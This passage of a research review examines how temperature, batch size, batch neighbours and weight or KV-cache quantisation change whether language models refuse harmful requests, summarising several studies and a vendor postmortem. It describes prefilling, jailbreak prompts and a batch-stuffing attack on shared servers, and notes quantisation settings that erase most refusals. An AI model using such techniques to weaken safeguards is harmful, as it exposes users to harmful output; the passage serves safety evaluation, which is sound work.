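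*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) reports similar variation with a judge at temperature 0. From run to run, 12% to 58% of greedy answers were identical, depending on the model, and 1.0% to 4.3% of labels flipped. The paper attributes the differences in text to changes in the batch. Flips in opposite directions nearly cancelled out. A difference of a point or two between two temperatures may therefore be no larger than the difference between two greedy runs.

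### Studies that compared temperature 0 with 0.7

Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) introduced *SORRY-Bench*, a set of 440 unsafe requests in 44 categories, from threats and fraud to unqualified legal advice. They normally sampled answers at temperature 0.7, but repeated the test on six models with greedy decoding. Four models complied slightly more often under greedy decoding, while Mistral-7B and OpenChat complied slightly less often. Llama-3-8B complied with 22% of the requests at temperature 0.7 and 23% under greedy decoding, and Llama-3-70B with 35% and 36%. They concluded that greedy decoding had no significant effect.

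The largest difference was in Vicuna-7B, which complied with 32% of requests at a temperature of 0.7 and 37% under greedy decoding. The paper elsewhere gives this model's rate at 0.7 as 35%, so part of the gap may be random variation. Xie and colleagues compared only the overall rates, which can hide cases where some responses changed from refusal to compliance and others changed from compliance to refusal.

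Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, got a different result with the same 440 requests. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on two general question-and-answer collections, neither of which contained safety-related questions. They trained five copies of each model on each collection, using a different random seed each time, and tested every copy at temperatures 0 and 0.7.

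The Llama-based models always had a higher average rate of harmful compliance at temperature 0.7. Temperature had no discernible effect on the Mistral-based models. The increase for Llama was small, and the ranges across the five copies overlapped, so a researcher with only one copy might have reached the opposite conclusion. In the most extreme case, the rate ranged from 73% to 82% across copies trained in the same way. The Llama model has only a billion parameters, so larger models may respond to temperature differently.

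Fraser and colleagues also used min-p sampling, which removes any token whose probability is below a set fraction of the top token's. With their setting of 0.1 and a temperature of 0.7, the server would exclude every token whose logit is more than about 1.6 below the highest. Their test therefore left out many of the unlikely tokens that a server normally samples more often at higher temperatures. They recommend testing safety at all the sampling settings available to users, including extreme combinations.

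### Why the studies disagree

A model's greedy answers affect which way its score can move. Suppose a model refuses 80 of 100 requests at temperature 0, and each label has a 10% chance of changing when the server samples at temperature 1. On average, 8 refusals become compliance and 2 compliant answers become refusals, so compliance rises by 6 points. If the model refused only 20 of the 100, compliance would fall by 6 points with the same 10% churn.

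This can't be the whole explanation, because the results of the SORRY-Bench comparison are the opposite of what the example predicts. The two models that complied most often under greedy decoding complied slightly more at temperature 0.7, while the other four complied slightly less. Real labels don't all have the same chance of changing, and the chance may depend on how each model learned to refuse. Fraser and colleagues used the same requests and fine-tuned judge as Xie and colleagues, but compressed the judge to 4 bits. The difference between their Llama results therefore probably comes from the models or the sampling settings.

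Judges also treat unusual answers differently. Xie and colleagues count an answer as compliance if it gives substantial help, even with a warning, while Larsen's judge could label the same answer partial compliance. Xie and colleagues count nonsense as refusal, so a temperature high enough to produce it would make a model look safer. Howard and colleagues counted incoherent answers as neither refusals nor non-refusals. Judges also differ in accuracy: in SORRY-Bench, a judge based on fixed phrases scored 37% and the fine-tuned judge scored 81%, on a scale where 0% is chance and 100% is perfect agreement with human labels.

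Temperature has the most effect on borderline requests, so the choice of requests matters. Larsen sorted the requests into topics by keyword. In 89% of the 112 copyright-related requests, fewer than 16 of the 20 answers had the same label. None of the 15 requests about self-harm was this unstable. Temperature would therefore appear to have a much larger effect in a test set with many copyright requests than in one about self-harm.

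Howard and colleagues found a clear effect partly because they used higher temperatures and measured change in only one direction. At temperature 2, the models still refused between 84% and 98% of the prompts they had refused at temperature 0, depending on the model and test set. The researchers tested only prompts that the model had refused at temperature 0, so they could count lost refusals but not new refusals among the other prompts.

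On one set of harmful and harmless prompts, sampling at temperature 1.0 preserved 98.5% of the refusals that Llama-3.1-8B gave under greedy decoding. This fell to 97.5% at temperature 1.5 and 92.1% at temperature 2. But the share of all answers that matched the expected behaviour rose slightly, from 83.8% at temperature 1.0 to 84.3% at 1.5, before falling to 82.4% at 2.

Across these studies, sampling at temperatures up to 1 clearly makes individual labels less stable but has no consistent effect on the overall refusal rate. The studies tested open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Most had 7 to 12 billion, more than the 1 to 4 billion typical of the other safety tests of serving conditions.

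### Keeping greedy refusals at a high temperature

Howard and colleagues developed refusal-gated decoding for operators who want varied answers without losing refusals. The server first generates a few tokens greedily. If they match the opening of a known refusal, it continues greedily and returns the refusal, provided the text still matches at the end. Otherwise it discards these tokens and samples a new answer at the high temperature, reusing the prompt's KV cache.

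At temperature 2, the method preserved an average of 98.3% of greedy refusals, up from 91.9% without it. The typical delay for prompts that the model did not refuse grew by 2.2% to 4.3%. The method can't correct a greedy answer that was already harmful, and a change of batch could still alter the first few tokens and therefore whether the model refuses.

### Anthropic's sampling faults in 2025

Serving software can sample differently from the way an operator's recorded settings specify. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three serving faults that degraded answers from the company's Claude models between August and early September 2025.

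One was a routing error that began on 5 August and sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for very long prompts. It affected about 0.8% of the model's requests at first. A routine change to load balancing between servers then raised the share to 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Later messages from an affected user were likely to go to the same wrong server.

Another fault came from a misconfiguration on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. It sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should have been rare, so an English answer might contain a Thai or Chinese word.

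The third fault involved sampling, precision and batch size. Anthropic uses top-p sampling, typically with a threshold of 0.99 or 0.999. In December 2024, its engineers found that the TPU servers occasionally dropped the most probable token when the temperature was 0. The models computed token probabilities in BF16, but the compiler, which translates code into chip instructions, converted some operations to FP32 for speed. Operations at different precisions could then give different tokens the highest probability.

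In a hypothetical example, the most probable token has a probability of 0.4003, which rounds to about 0.4004 in BF16. If one step records the rounded value as the highest probability and a second step keeps only tokens whose unrounded probability is at least that high, the second step discards the most probable token.

The engineers added a workaround for temperature 0. In late August 2025 they rewrote the sampling code to fix the precision problem and removed the workaround, which had been hiding another bug in the approximate version of top-k that the servers used to find the most probable tokens quickly. The approximation was supposed to be inaccurate only for the least likely tokens. It sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only at certain batch sizes and with certain model configurations, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

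Anthropic confirmed that this bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and believes it may also have affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. The company switched to an exact top-k and moved more operations to FP32, which slightly reduced efficiency. It warned that the corrected code might treat tokens near the top-p threshold slightly differently, so some users might need to adjust top-p.

Rounding differences normally change the token only at near ties, but this bug could remove a token that led by a large margin. Anthropic's usual checks, including safety evaluations, missed the problems, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company said it would start running quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. The postmortem gives no refusal rates, so it doesn't show whether any of the faults made harmful answers more common.

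## Tests of refusal at different batch sizes

Changing the batch size can change whether a small model refuses a harmful request, but it rarely does. Kadadekar brought together four studies of this effect in a May 2026 workshop paper. In Study A, about 0.5% of safety labels changed when a prompt ran in a batch instead of alone, and a manual check lowered the estimate to about 0.16%. Study B tested more models, Study C tested the effect of the batch's contents, and Study D tested vLLM's batch-invariant mode.

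### One prompt under two conditions

Kadadekar uses a paired test. The server runs each prompt alone and then in a batch, with the same weights and greedy decoding, and a scorer labels both answers. Comparing each prompt with itself prevents differences between easy and hard prompts from affecting the result. Greedy decoding involves no random sampling, so a changed label suggests that either the serving conditions changed the answer or the scorer labelled two similar answers differently.

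Studies A and B used batch sizes of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. Most of their tests used synchronised batching, and a smaller set used true batching, with all the prompts in one call. The flip rate in these studies is churn, counted over all comparisons with the lone run.

The paper draws on technical reports from a project called Banterhearts. The table shows the prompts that Studies B and C used for each model.

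| Prompt set | Prompts | What the label records | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 100 | Refusal of openly harmful instructions | Safety |
| Jailbreak prompts | 120 | Refusal of harmful requests disguised, for example, as role play | Safety |
| BBQ | 198 | Avoiding a stereotype | Safety |
| TruthfulQA | 50 | Avoiding a common misconception | Safety in the technical reports, capability in the paper's appendix |
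| MMLU | 285 | Correct answer to an exam question | Capability |
| ARC-Challenge | 200 | Correct answer to a science question | Capability |

The capability questions are controls. If batching changes the answers to these questions as often as it changes refusals, the model is unstable in general and its refusals are not especially fragile. But only 220 of the 468 safety prompts test refusal, so a "safety flip" in these studies often does not involve refusal.

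Answers to the controls are also shorter than answers to the safety prompts. In *Technical Report 138 v2* (2026), the report behind Study A, answers to safety prompts took 2.7 to 4.8 times as long to generate as answers to capability questions, depending on the model. Batching changes longer answers more often, so this difference alone could account for part of any gap between the two flip rates.

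### Three small models on a laptop GPU

Study A tested Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-1.5B in FP16, using vLLM on a laptop GPU. Across 31,410 scored answers, including those from the study's other phases, safety labels flipped in 0.51% of comparisons and capability labels in 0.14%. True batching gave a safety flip rate of 0.80%, and its results agreed with those of synchronised batching 99.4% of the time. The timing of separate requests therefore can't explain most of the effect.

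The project then repeated the test on 187 prompts per model, chosen because their labels had flipped before or their scores lay near the boundary. Safety labels flipped in 27 of 1,605 comparisons (1.68%) and capability labels in 5 of 1,200 (0.42%). These rates are higher partly because of how the project chose the prompts, so they don't apply to ordinary traffic. Between 7% and 11% of the answers changed wording when run in a batch, so most wording changes did not change the label.

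*Technical Report 138 v2* treats the gap at a batch size of 8 as statistically significant, with 6 safety flips, no capability flips and a p-value of 0.033. The correction it names for 20 comparisons requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.0025, so the result doesn't survive the correction, although the paper says it does. The case for a gap in the rerun depends on the total over all batch sizes, which counts the same prompts up to five times.

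### Flips that came from the scorer

A pattern matcher labelled the answers in Study A. It initially matched "I can't" only with a straight apostrophe, so it recorded compliance when a model used a curly one. This created five false flips, all from one AdvBench prompt at several batch sizes. Fixing the fault reduced the flagged flips in the original data from 49 to 44, and none of the remaining 44 came from AdvBench.

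A later review by hand removed far more flagged changes, with the reviewer judging only 17 of 63 to be genuine changes in behaviour. The other 46 (73%) were scoring artefacts, such as refusals worded in ways the pattern matcher didn't recognise. Kadadekar concludes that the true flip rate was about 0.16%. Multiplying the original 0.51% by 17/63 gives a similar figure, 0.14%.

The correction nearly removes the difference between safety and capability, since the automatic flip rate for capability questions was also 0.14%. Multiple-choice questions are easier to score because the scorer only has to find a letter. Much of the original gap may therefore reflect the difficulty of recognising refusals automatically.

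The corrected rate could be too high or too low. Only one person reviewed the answers, so there is no measure of how often a second reviewer would have disagreed. The review also covered only changes that the scorer had flagged, so it could remove false flips but couldn't find real ones that the scorer had missed, such as when an answer opens with an apology and then gives the harmful instructions.

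There is reason to suspect errors of both kinds. In the batch-size tests of the rerun, a second language model acting as judge agreed with the automatic scorer on only about 67% of answers. Corrected for chance, agreement was between 0.10 and 0.14, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Whether TruthfulQA counts as safety

The comparison between safety and capability also depends on how TruthfulQA is classified. The technical reports list it under safety, but the paper's appendix lists it under capability. The table gives the number of flips in the rerun, calculated from the rounded rates in *Technical Report 138 v2*.

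| Prompt set | Comparisons | Flips |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 390 | 0 |
| Jailbreak prompts | 435 | 5 |
| BBQ | 390 | 10 |
| TruthfulQA | 390 | 12 |
| MMLU | 600 | 5 |
| ARC-Challenge | 600 | 0 |

The safety flip rate is 4.0 times the capability rate when TruthfulQA is counted as a safety benchmark. When it is counted as a capability benchmark instead, the safety rate is 1.23% (15 flips in 1,215 comparisons) and the capability rate is 1.07% (17 in 1,590), so the ratio falls to about 1.15. The two sets that test refusal produced only 5 flips in 825 comparisons (0.6%).

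The same counts undermine a claim about the direction of the flips. *Technical Report 138 v2* labels 16 flips in the rerun "refusal to compliance" and 6 "compliance to refusal". But the refusal tests produced only 5 flips, so at least 17 of those 22 must have come from questions about stereotypes or misconceptions.

### Fifteen models

Study B tested whether the gap would appear in other models. Banterhearts Research Lab's *Technical Report 141* (2026) describes tests of seven models, and then eight more, on a larger Nvidia GPU. All the models ran in FP16 with greedy decoding.

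| Models | Safety flips | Capability flips | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 7 | 0.63% | 0.47% | 1.36 |
| Next 8 | 0.85% | 1.09% | 0.78 |
| All 15 | 0.75% | 0.80% | 0.94 |

Across all 15 models, batching changed safety labels about as often as capability labels. In the first seven models, TruthfulQA accounts for roughly 47 of the 104 changed safety labels but only about a tenth of the safety prompts. Counting it as a capability benchmark would change the rates for those models to about 0.39% for safety and 0.67% for capability, so capability labels, rather than safety labels, would have the higher rate.

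Models differed much more from one another than the two categories did. The safety flip rate ranged from 0.00% for TinyLlama-1.1B to 2.39% for Phi-2. How developers had trained a model to follow instructions didn't explain the differences. An analysis of the first seven models suggested that it did, with a p-value of 0.008, but three of the four training methods had only one model each. With at least three models per method, the p-value rose to 0.94.

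The best predictor of a model's safety flip rate was how often batching changed the text of its answers at all. The correlation between the two was 0.909 across the 15 models, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 0.97. The table shows both measures for the first seven models, along with the direction of the flips the scorer could classify.

| Model | Answers with changed text | Safety flips | Towards compliance | Towards refusal |
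|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 25.0% | 1.11% | 3 | 17 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 9.4% | 0.98% | 4 | 18 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 13.9% | 0.68% | 10 | 6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 6.1% | 0.47% | 0 | 11 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.9% | 0.43% | 3 | 7 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 7.5% | 0.38% | 4 | 5 |
| StableLM 2 Zephyr | 13.3% | 0.38% | 4 | 5 |

Some correlation between text changes and safety flips is inevitable, because a label normally changes only if the text does. Among these seven models the correlation is about 0.66, but it falls to about 0.12 without Phi-3.5-mini. In the full set, it stayed between 0.79 and 0.93 whichever model Kadadekar left out. StableLM changed its text more often than Qwen2.5-1.5B but had less than half the safety flip rate. Comparing texts is an easy way to spot a very unstable model, but it may not rank the others correctly.

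A low flip rate can also mean that a model seldom refuses. In the lab's count, SmolLM2 refused only 25 times, compared with 1,155 times for Phi-3.5-mini, so it had few refusals that could change to compliance, however fragile they were.

### Other people's requests in the batch

Study C kept the batch size at 8 and changed the other seven requests. In a shared service, an attacker could send many jailbreak prompts to try to weaken the model's refusals to other users. For most models, the arithmetic described earlier gives little reason to expect this to work.

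Banterhearts Research Lab's *Technical Report 143* (2026) reports results for the same three models and laptop GPU as Study A. The researchers ran each of the 468 safety prompts alone and in a batch with each of four sets of other prompts: seven harmless requests, seven jailbreak prompts, a mixture of the two, and seven requests that models normally refuse. The table shows the share of safe labels, which the report calls the refusal rate even though it includes results from BBQ and TruthfulQA.

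| Model | Alone | Harmless | Jailbreak | Mixed | Normally refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 65.6% | 65.3% | 65.6% | 65.2% | 65.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 77.2% | 76.8% | 76.2% | 76.3% | 76.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 79.6% | 78.9% | 78.7% | 78.6% | 79.0% |

No difference from the lone run exceeded 1.1 percentage points, and none was statistically significant. The study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 4.7 points, so its results can rule out a large effect but not an effect of one or two points. An earlier phase of Study A also found no significant effect of neighbours.

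The main weakness is that the researchers could confirm that requests had shared a batch for only 2,466 of 11,151 observations (22.1%). The others may also have run together, but if none did, most of the data would compare requests run alone with other requests run alone. A real effect of 10 points would then appear as about 2 points, which the study would probably have missed.

The researchers also varied when the neighbours arrived, from one second before the target prompt to one second after it. Llama-3.2-1B received 120 or 121 safe labels out of 200 at every timing. Timing may have no effect, or vLLM's scheduler may have formed similar batches each time. The model didn't refuse jailbreak prompts more often when their neighbours were prompts it normally refuses. At most one label in 120 changed in any of those comparisons.

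### Fifty-five rows in batch-invariant mode

Study D tested whether the order of additions caused the flips in Study A. Kadadekar took 55 rows whose automatic scores had changed in that study, where a row is one prompt on one model in one batch condition. He reran them on an H100 GPU, once with standard vLLM and once in batch-invariant mode, which fixes the order of additions.

| vLLM mode | Rows | Text changed | Label flipped |
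|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 55 | 25 | 22 |
| Batch-invariant | 55 | 0 | 0 |

The result is good evidence that the flips in these rows came from kernels whose arithmetic depends on the batch. If random variation between runs or faults in the server's request handling had caused them, some texts would probably still have changed in batch-invariant mode. The unchanged texts are stronger evidence than the unchanged labels, because comparing texts directly catches every change in wording, including changes in behaviour that a scorer might miss.

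Kadadekar selected the 55 rows because their scores had already changed, so the 22 flips among them don't mean that 40% of refusals are unstable. Because those scores were automatic, some of the 22 may be scoring artefacts like those in Study A. All 22 involved safety prompts, but this is weak evidence on whether safety is more fragile, since the selection depended on the same uneven scoring.

The other 33 rows kept their labels on the H100 even with standard vLLM. A prompt that flips on one GPU and software version may be stable on another, so a developer can't make one list of unstable prompts and reuse it everywhere.

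### Towards compliance or towards refusal

The safety risk depends on the number of flips and their direction, and the studies' findings differ on the direction. In the table, "less safe" covers changes from refusal to compliance and changes to a more stereotyped or less truthful answer.

| Study | GPU | Less safe | Safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, after the apostrophe fix | RTX 4080 Laptop | 26 | 18 |
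| B, 15 models | RTX PRO 6000 | 81 | 159 |
| C, three kinds of neighbours | RTX 4080 Laptop | 28 | 3 |

The small majority in Study A could easily be due to chance (p = 0.29). *Technical Report 138 v2* reports a stronger result for the refusal tests alone, where 13 of 17 flips were towards compliance (p = 0.049). However, those 17 include the five false flips caused by the curly apostrophe. Without them, 8 of 12 flips were towards compliance (p ≈ 0.39).

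The larger majorities in Studies B and C are less convincing than they look, because their p-values are valid only if the flips are independent. The flips aren't independent, because the researchers compared several batch conditions with the same lone run. Suppose a prompt is almost tied between refusal and compliance. If the model refuses in the lone run and complies at all five larger batch sizes, this one prompt adds five flips towards compliance. If the model complies in the lone run and refuses at the larger batch sizes, the prompt adds five flips towards refusal.

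Llama-3.2-1B appeared to change in opposite directions in the two studies. In Study A, all ten of its flagged changes were in the less safe direction, although up to five may have been the false flips. In Study B, which ran on a different GPU, all 11 of its directional flips were towards refusal, but they could have come from as few as four prompts, because the same prompt can flip at several batch sizes. The two GPUs may have rounded a few near ties differently in the lone run, which could have reversed the apparent direction for the whole model.

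Study D points the same way. Of the 22 rows that flipped again on the H100, only 15 flipped in their original direction.

Study C has a similar problem. Its 28 less safe flips could have come from as few as 12 combinations of model and prompt, each counted under up to three kinds of neighbours. The paper's total leaves out the batches of normally refused requests, which had 8 less safe flips and 3 safer ones. Including them gives 36 less safe flips out of 42. When the researchers compared the harmless batches with the other three kinds, 14 flips were less safe and 12 were safer. The imbalance therefore appears mainly in comparisons with the lone run.

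Few of these flips appear to involve a harmful request. Between the lone run and the batch with jailbreak neighbours, the number of safe labels fell by about one each on AdvBench and the jailbreak prompts, across all three models. It fell by about four on TruthfulQA and three on BBQ.

The researchers also added the test of direction after seeing the data. Of the four kinds of neighbours, only the mixed batch still shows a significant imbalance after a strict correction for four comparisons.

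Flips in opposite directions also keep the net shift small. The average safety score across the first seven models of Study B changed by at most 0.34 percentage points between the lone run and any batch size.

### From a "safety tax" to a test of each server

The paper makes much weaker claims than *Technical Report 138 v2*, the report behind Study A. The report concludes that batching imposes a "small but measurable safety tax" that is "directionally unsafe", and it rejects the idea that batching mostly causes harmless changes of wording. It advises operators of safety-critical systems to prefer a batch size of 1 or validate the exact batch sizes they use.

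Kadadekar keeps the finding that batching can change a refusal. He drops the general claim that it affects safety more than capability, because Study B didn't reproduce that difference. He also says the direction of flips depends on the set of models. Where the studies conflict, he favours the larger one or the one that tests the mechanism more directly.

The report on Study C had to change in the opposite direction. The lab withdrew the first version because it claimed no effect at all and left out the imbalance in the direction of flips. That version also contained figures that the lab couldn't trace to the data.

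The paper recommends testing refusal with the batch size and kernels that an operator will use, adding capability questions to the same test, and reporting rare flips separately from average scores. It doesn't advise against batching. Kadadekar would check quantisation first because it had much larger effects in related studies, followed by batch size and then the contents of the batch.

Some of the paper's figures, including the flip rate of 0.80% under true batching, still come from automatic scores. If only 17 in 63 of those flips were genuine, as in the hand review, the rate would be about 0.2%. The results of Study B also come from pattern matching alone. For Study C, the paper's appendix describes a language model as judge, but its limitations section and the technical report both describe automatic pattern matching.

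### Larger models, quantised models and other research groups

Kadadekar makes no claim about very large models, models split across several GPUs, or sampling at temperatures above 0. Banterhearts Research Lab also ran three models of 7.2 to 14.8 billion parameters, with 21,204 scored answers, but the combined results cover 15 other models. The published flip rates for those 15 therefore can't show whether refusals become more stable as models grow.

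The four studies come from one research programme and share prompt sets, scoring methods and several models, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than a replication by another group would be. Two studies described earlier, Larsen's on larger models and *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, show that safety labels can change between greedy runs. Neither compared a lone run with a fixed series of batch sizes, so they don't confirm Kadadekar's flip rates.

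The true-batching tests and Studies B, C and D used FP16 weights. Study A included quantised models in a separate phase, but that phase varied the number of simultaneous requests on a server that may have processed them one at a time. Patodiya's results on prefix reuse suggest that 4-bit weights increase the number of flips. Kadadekar's paired test could test whether they also do so under batching, if each quantised model ran both alone and in a confirmed batch.

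## Quantisation tested together with temperature and with server load

Operators of quantised models usually sample at a temperature above 0 and serve many requests at once, but most safety tests vary only one of precision, temperature and server load. A developer can add up the results of separate tests if the effects are independent. Otherwise, testing a 4-bit model at temperature 0 and a 16-bit model at temperature 1 does not show how the 4-bit model behaves at temperature 1. A few studies have varied two settings together, and their results depend on how quantisation alone affects refusal, which researchers have mostly tested with greedy decoding.

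### How much change to expect from a harmless difference

Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared 16-bit and quantised versions of three chat models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. All the main tests used greedy decoding. When Kaya generated 100 replies twice from the same 16-bit weights, the two sets were identical, so random variation between runs could not explain the differences between versions.

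Kaya used an 8-bit version of each model to measure how many labels change when the model has not changed in any important way, since the 8-bit versions predict ordinary text almost exactly as well as the originals. In the main test, Kaya gave each model 562 harmful requests and supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply to each, a technique called prefilling. The model then either continued the harmful answer or abandoned it, and a language model judged the results. In the table, a positive net shift means more harmful answers than the 16-bit version gave.

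| Model | 8-bit churn | 8-bit net shift | 4-bit churn | 4-bit net shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 9.6% | +0.7 points | 18.0% | +6.2 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 10.1% | −1.2 points | 18.5% | 0.0 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 3.0% | −1.2 points | 8.0% | −1.6 points |

None of the net shifts at 8 bits is statistically significant, even though up to a tenth of the labels changed. Quantising Llama-3.2-3B to 4 bits changed 104 labels, 52 in each direction. A changed label on one prompt is therefore poor evidence that quantisation has weakened a model. Labels also changed more often than they would in ordinary use, because prefilling leaves many replies close to the boundary between complying and refusing.

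### Two shifts in opposite directions

Only Qwen2.5-3B shifted significantly in this test. Its rate of harmful answers rose from 18.0% to 24.2% at 4 bits, with 68 labels changing towards harm and 33 away from it. Kaya also labelled 400 pairs of replies from the three models by hand, without knowing which version had produced each reply, and estimated a much larger shift of 19.4 points for Qwen2.5-3B (95% interval 6 to 33).

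The two estimates differ largely because Kaya stopped every reply at 128 tokens. The judge tended to count a reply as harmful only if the harmful content had already appeared, while Kaya also counted replies that had clearly begun to provide it. Both methods show a shift in the same direction, but its size is uncertain, and Kaya was the only human annotator.

In another test, the models answered 400 jailbreak prompts without any prefilling. Llama-3.2-3B's compliance rate fell from 45.0% to 34.8% at 4 bits but did not change significantly at 8 bits. The 4-bit model also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak (15.2%, up from 9.5%), while its refusals of plainly worded harmless requests hardly changed, so it had not become better at recognising harm. Qwen2.5-3B showed no significant shift on the jailbreak prompts, and Qwen3-4B showed none in either test.

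### Reversing the rounding error

These shifts might occur because refusal is sensitive to any disturbance of that size, or because the particular pattern of rounding errors matters. To distinguish between these explanations, Kaya built 16-bit models with artificial errors.

In the earlier example of INT4 rounding, a weight of 0.23 became 0.20, an error of −0.03. Reversing the error gives 0.26, halving it gives 0.215 and doubling it gives 0.17. Kaya made each of these changes to every quantised weight in the model. Six other versions had errors of the same overall size but in a random pattern. Three of them shuffled the real errors among nearby weights, and three used random noise. The table shows the net shift in harmful or compliant answers for the two combinations of model and test in which 4-bit quantisation had an effect.

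| Change to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, prefilled start | Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Actual 4-bit version | +6.2 points | −10.3 points |
| Half the rounding error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Twice the rounding error | +10.7 | −17.8 |
| Reversed rounding error | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Six random errors, average | +0.4 | −1.1 |

The shift grows with the error and changes sign when the error does. Neither reversed model differs significantly from the original, but both differ clearly from the actual 4-bit version. The direction of the shift therefore depends mainly on the specific rounding errors.

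Individual random errors had large effects that the average does not show, ranging from −7.3 to +6.5 points in Llama-3.2-3B. The three shuffled versions averaged −4.8 points, almost half the real shift, so part of that model's response may not depend on the exact pattern. Six random versions are too few to settle this.

If the pattern matters, two 4-bit versions of the same model can behave differently. AWQ reproduced the shift in Qwen2.5-3B (+4.8 points) but not in Llama-3.2-3B (+1.0). The Q4_K_M versions for llama.cpp showed no significant shift in either model, although they changed 12% to 16% of the labels. Checking how well a model predicts text would not reliably find the affected versions. Applying half the rounding error to Llama-3.2-3B barely changed its predictions but made it 5.8 points less compliant.

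### Quality scores that miss lost refusals

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested the same problem with measures of answer quality, namely coherence and similarity to reference answers. It compared 51 combinations of model and format, covering six models of up to about 7 billion parameters. It looked for versions whose quality fell by no more than 2 points while their refusal rate fell by at least 10, because a developer who checked quality first would probably approve them.

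| Format | Versions tested | Quality held but refusals fell | Largest change in judged refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 4 | 0 | 2.6 points |
| Q5_K_M | 6 | 0 | 2.7 points |
| Q4_K_M | 6 | 0 | 2.7 points |
| Q3_K_S | 6 | 1 | 8.2 points |
| Q2_K | 6 | 1 | 16.4 points |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 5 | 3 | 56.8 points |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 6 | 4 | 51.4 points |

The first count uses Kadadekar's direct measure of refusal and the last column uses a language-model judge, so the two don't match exactly. In the worst case, the refusal rate of a GPTQ version of Llama-3.2-1B fell by 68 points while its main similarity score rose by 8.5 points. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabelled 11,470 answers and agreed with the original judge on 89.9% of them. Its labels did not change which versions counted as dangerous.

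Kadadekar also built a warning score from changes in how a model words its refusals, such as whether it still uses its usual opening. The score flagged all nine dangerous versions and one borderline case, and cleared 23 of the 45 quantised versions. He set the score's weights using those same versions, so it would need recalibrating for other models or software.

Kadadekar's results for Llama-3.2-3B conflict with Kaya's. Kadadekar found that AWQ and GPTQ each cut refusals by more than 20 points, while Kaya found that AWQ made no significant difference and GPTQ slightly reduced compliance. The two studies used different prompts and software. Both methods also use sample text to choose the weights, so two versions of a model quantised by the same method can have different rounding errors. The method and number of bits are not enough to predict how a model will refuse.

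### Compressing only the cache

Compressing the KV cache can change a model's refusals even when the weights stay at 16 bits. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, tested this with greedy decoding on eleven models of 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. They measured the share of the original model's refusals that became compliance. This measure excludes changes from compliance to refusal, so it is neither churn nor net shift.

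| Model | Bits per cached number | Refusals that became compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 0.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 4 | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4 | 90.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 58.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2 | 91.8% |

No number of bits below 16 worked equally well for every model. When Mistral-7B lost its refusals, its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by only 3%, which gave almost no warning. Qwen2.5-7B's perplexity at 6 bits was already 1,803 times the original value, so any quality check would have caught the problem. Many of its refusals were probably lost because the model had stopped working properly.

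The damage comes partly from a shared scale, as in the earlier example of a neighbour's large activations. Here the large values are in a few positions of the request's own keys and values, and some models depend on the smaller values at the other positions to refuse. Giving each group of 64 positions its own scale cut the loss in Gemma-2-9B at 2 bits from about 92% to 2.7%. For Qwen2.5-7B at 4 bits, keeping the first two layers of the cache at 16 bits cut the loss from 90.3% to 1.9% and made the cache 7% larger.

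The researchers also tested vLLM's FP8 cache. Qwen2.5-7B lost 30.3% of its refusals with the variant that has 5 exponent bits and 2 fraction bits, and 7.1% with the variant that has 4 exponent bits and 3 fraction bits. In a simulation with evenly spaced 8-bit values, it lost only 0.2%. The label "8-bit cache" therefore covers three formats with quite different results.

### What an interaction is

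Two settings interact if the effect of one depends on the value of the other. Suppose a 16-bit model gives harmful answers to 2% of requests at temperature 0 and 4% at temperature 1, and the 4-bit version gives them to 10% at temperature 0. To test for an interaction, a researcher has to work out what the 4-bit version's rate would be at temperature 1 without one, and that depends on the scale used to measure the effects.

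| Scale | Effect of temperature at 16 bits | Rate predicted for 4 bits at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | +2 points | 12% |
| Odds | × 2.04 | 18.5% |
| Ratio of rates | × 2 | 20% |

The odds of an event with probability h are h/(1 − h). A rate of 10% has odds of 0.111. Multiplying by 2.04 gives 0.227, which corresponds to a rate of 0.227/1.227, or 18.5%.

If the 4-bit model's measured rate at temperature 1 were 15%, the interaction in points would be

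15 − 10 − 4 + 2 = +3

so the combination would be worse than the separate effects suggest. In odds, the same result would be better than they suggest, because 15% is below 18.5%. Neither description is wrong. Points are more useful to an operator who wants to know how many extra harmful answers to expect, while common statistical models for yes-or-no outcomes use odds. A report that there was "no interaction" is incomplete unless it names the scale.

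### Why rounding might matter more at temperature 1

Quantisation can make a model less safe at temperature 1 even when it has no visible effect at temperature 0. Suppose the first token of a refusal has a logit 4 higher than the first token of a compliant answer, and rounding reduces the difference to 3. With greedy decoding, the model refuses in both cases. At temperature 1, the chance of sampling the compliant token rises from 1.8% to 4.7%. The table shows that the effect is different when the two tokens are nearly tied.

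| Lead of the refusal token, 16-bit to 4-bit | Change in compliance at temperature 0 | Change in compliance at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 3 | 0 points | +2.9 points |
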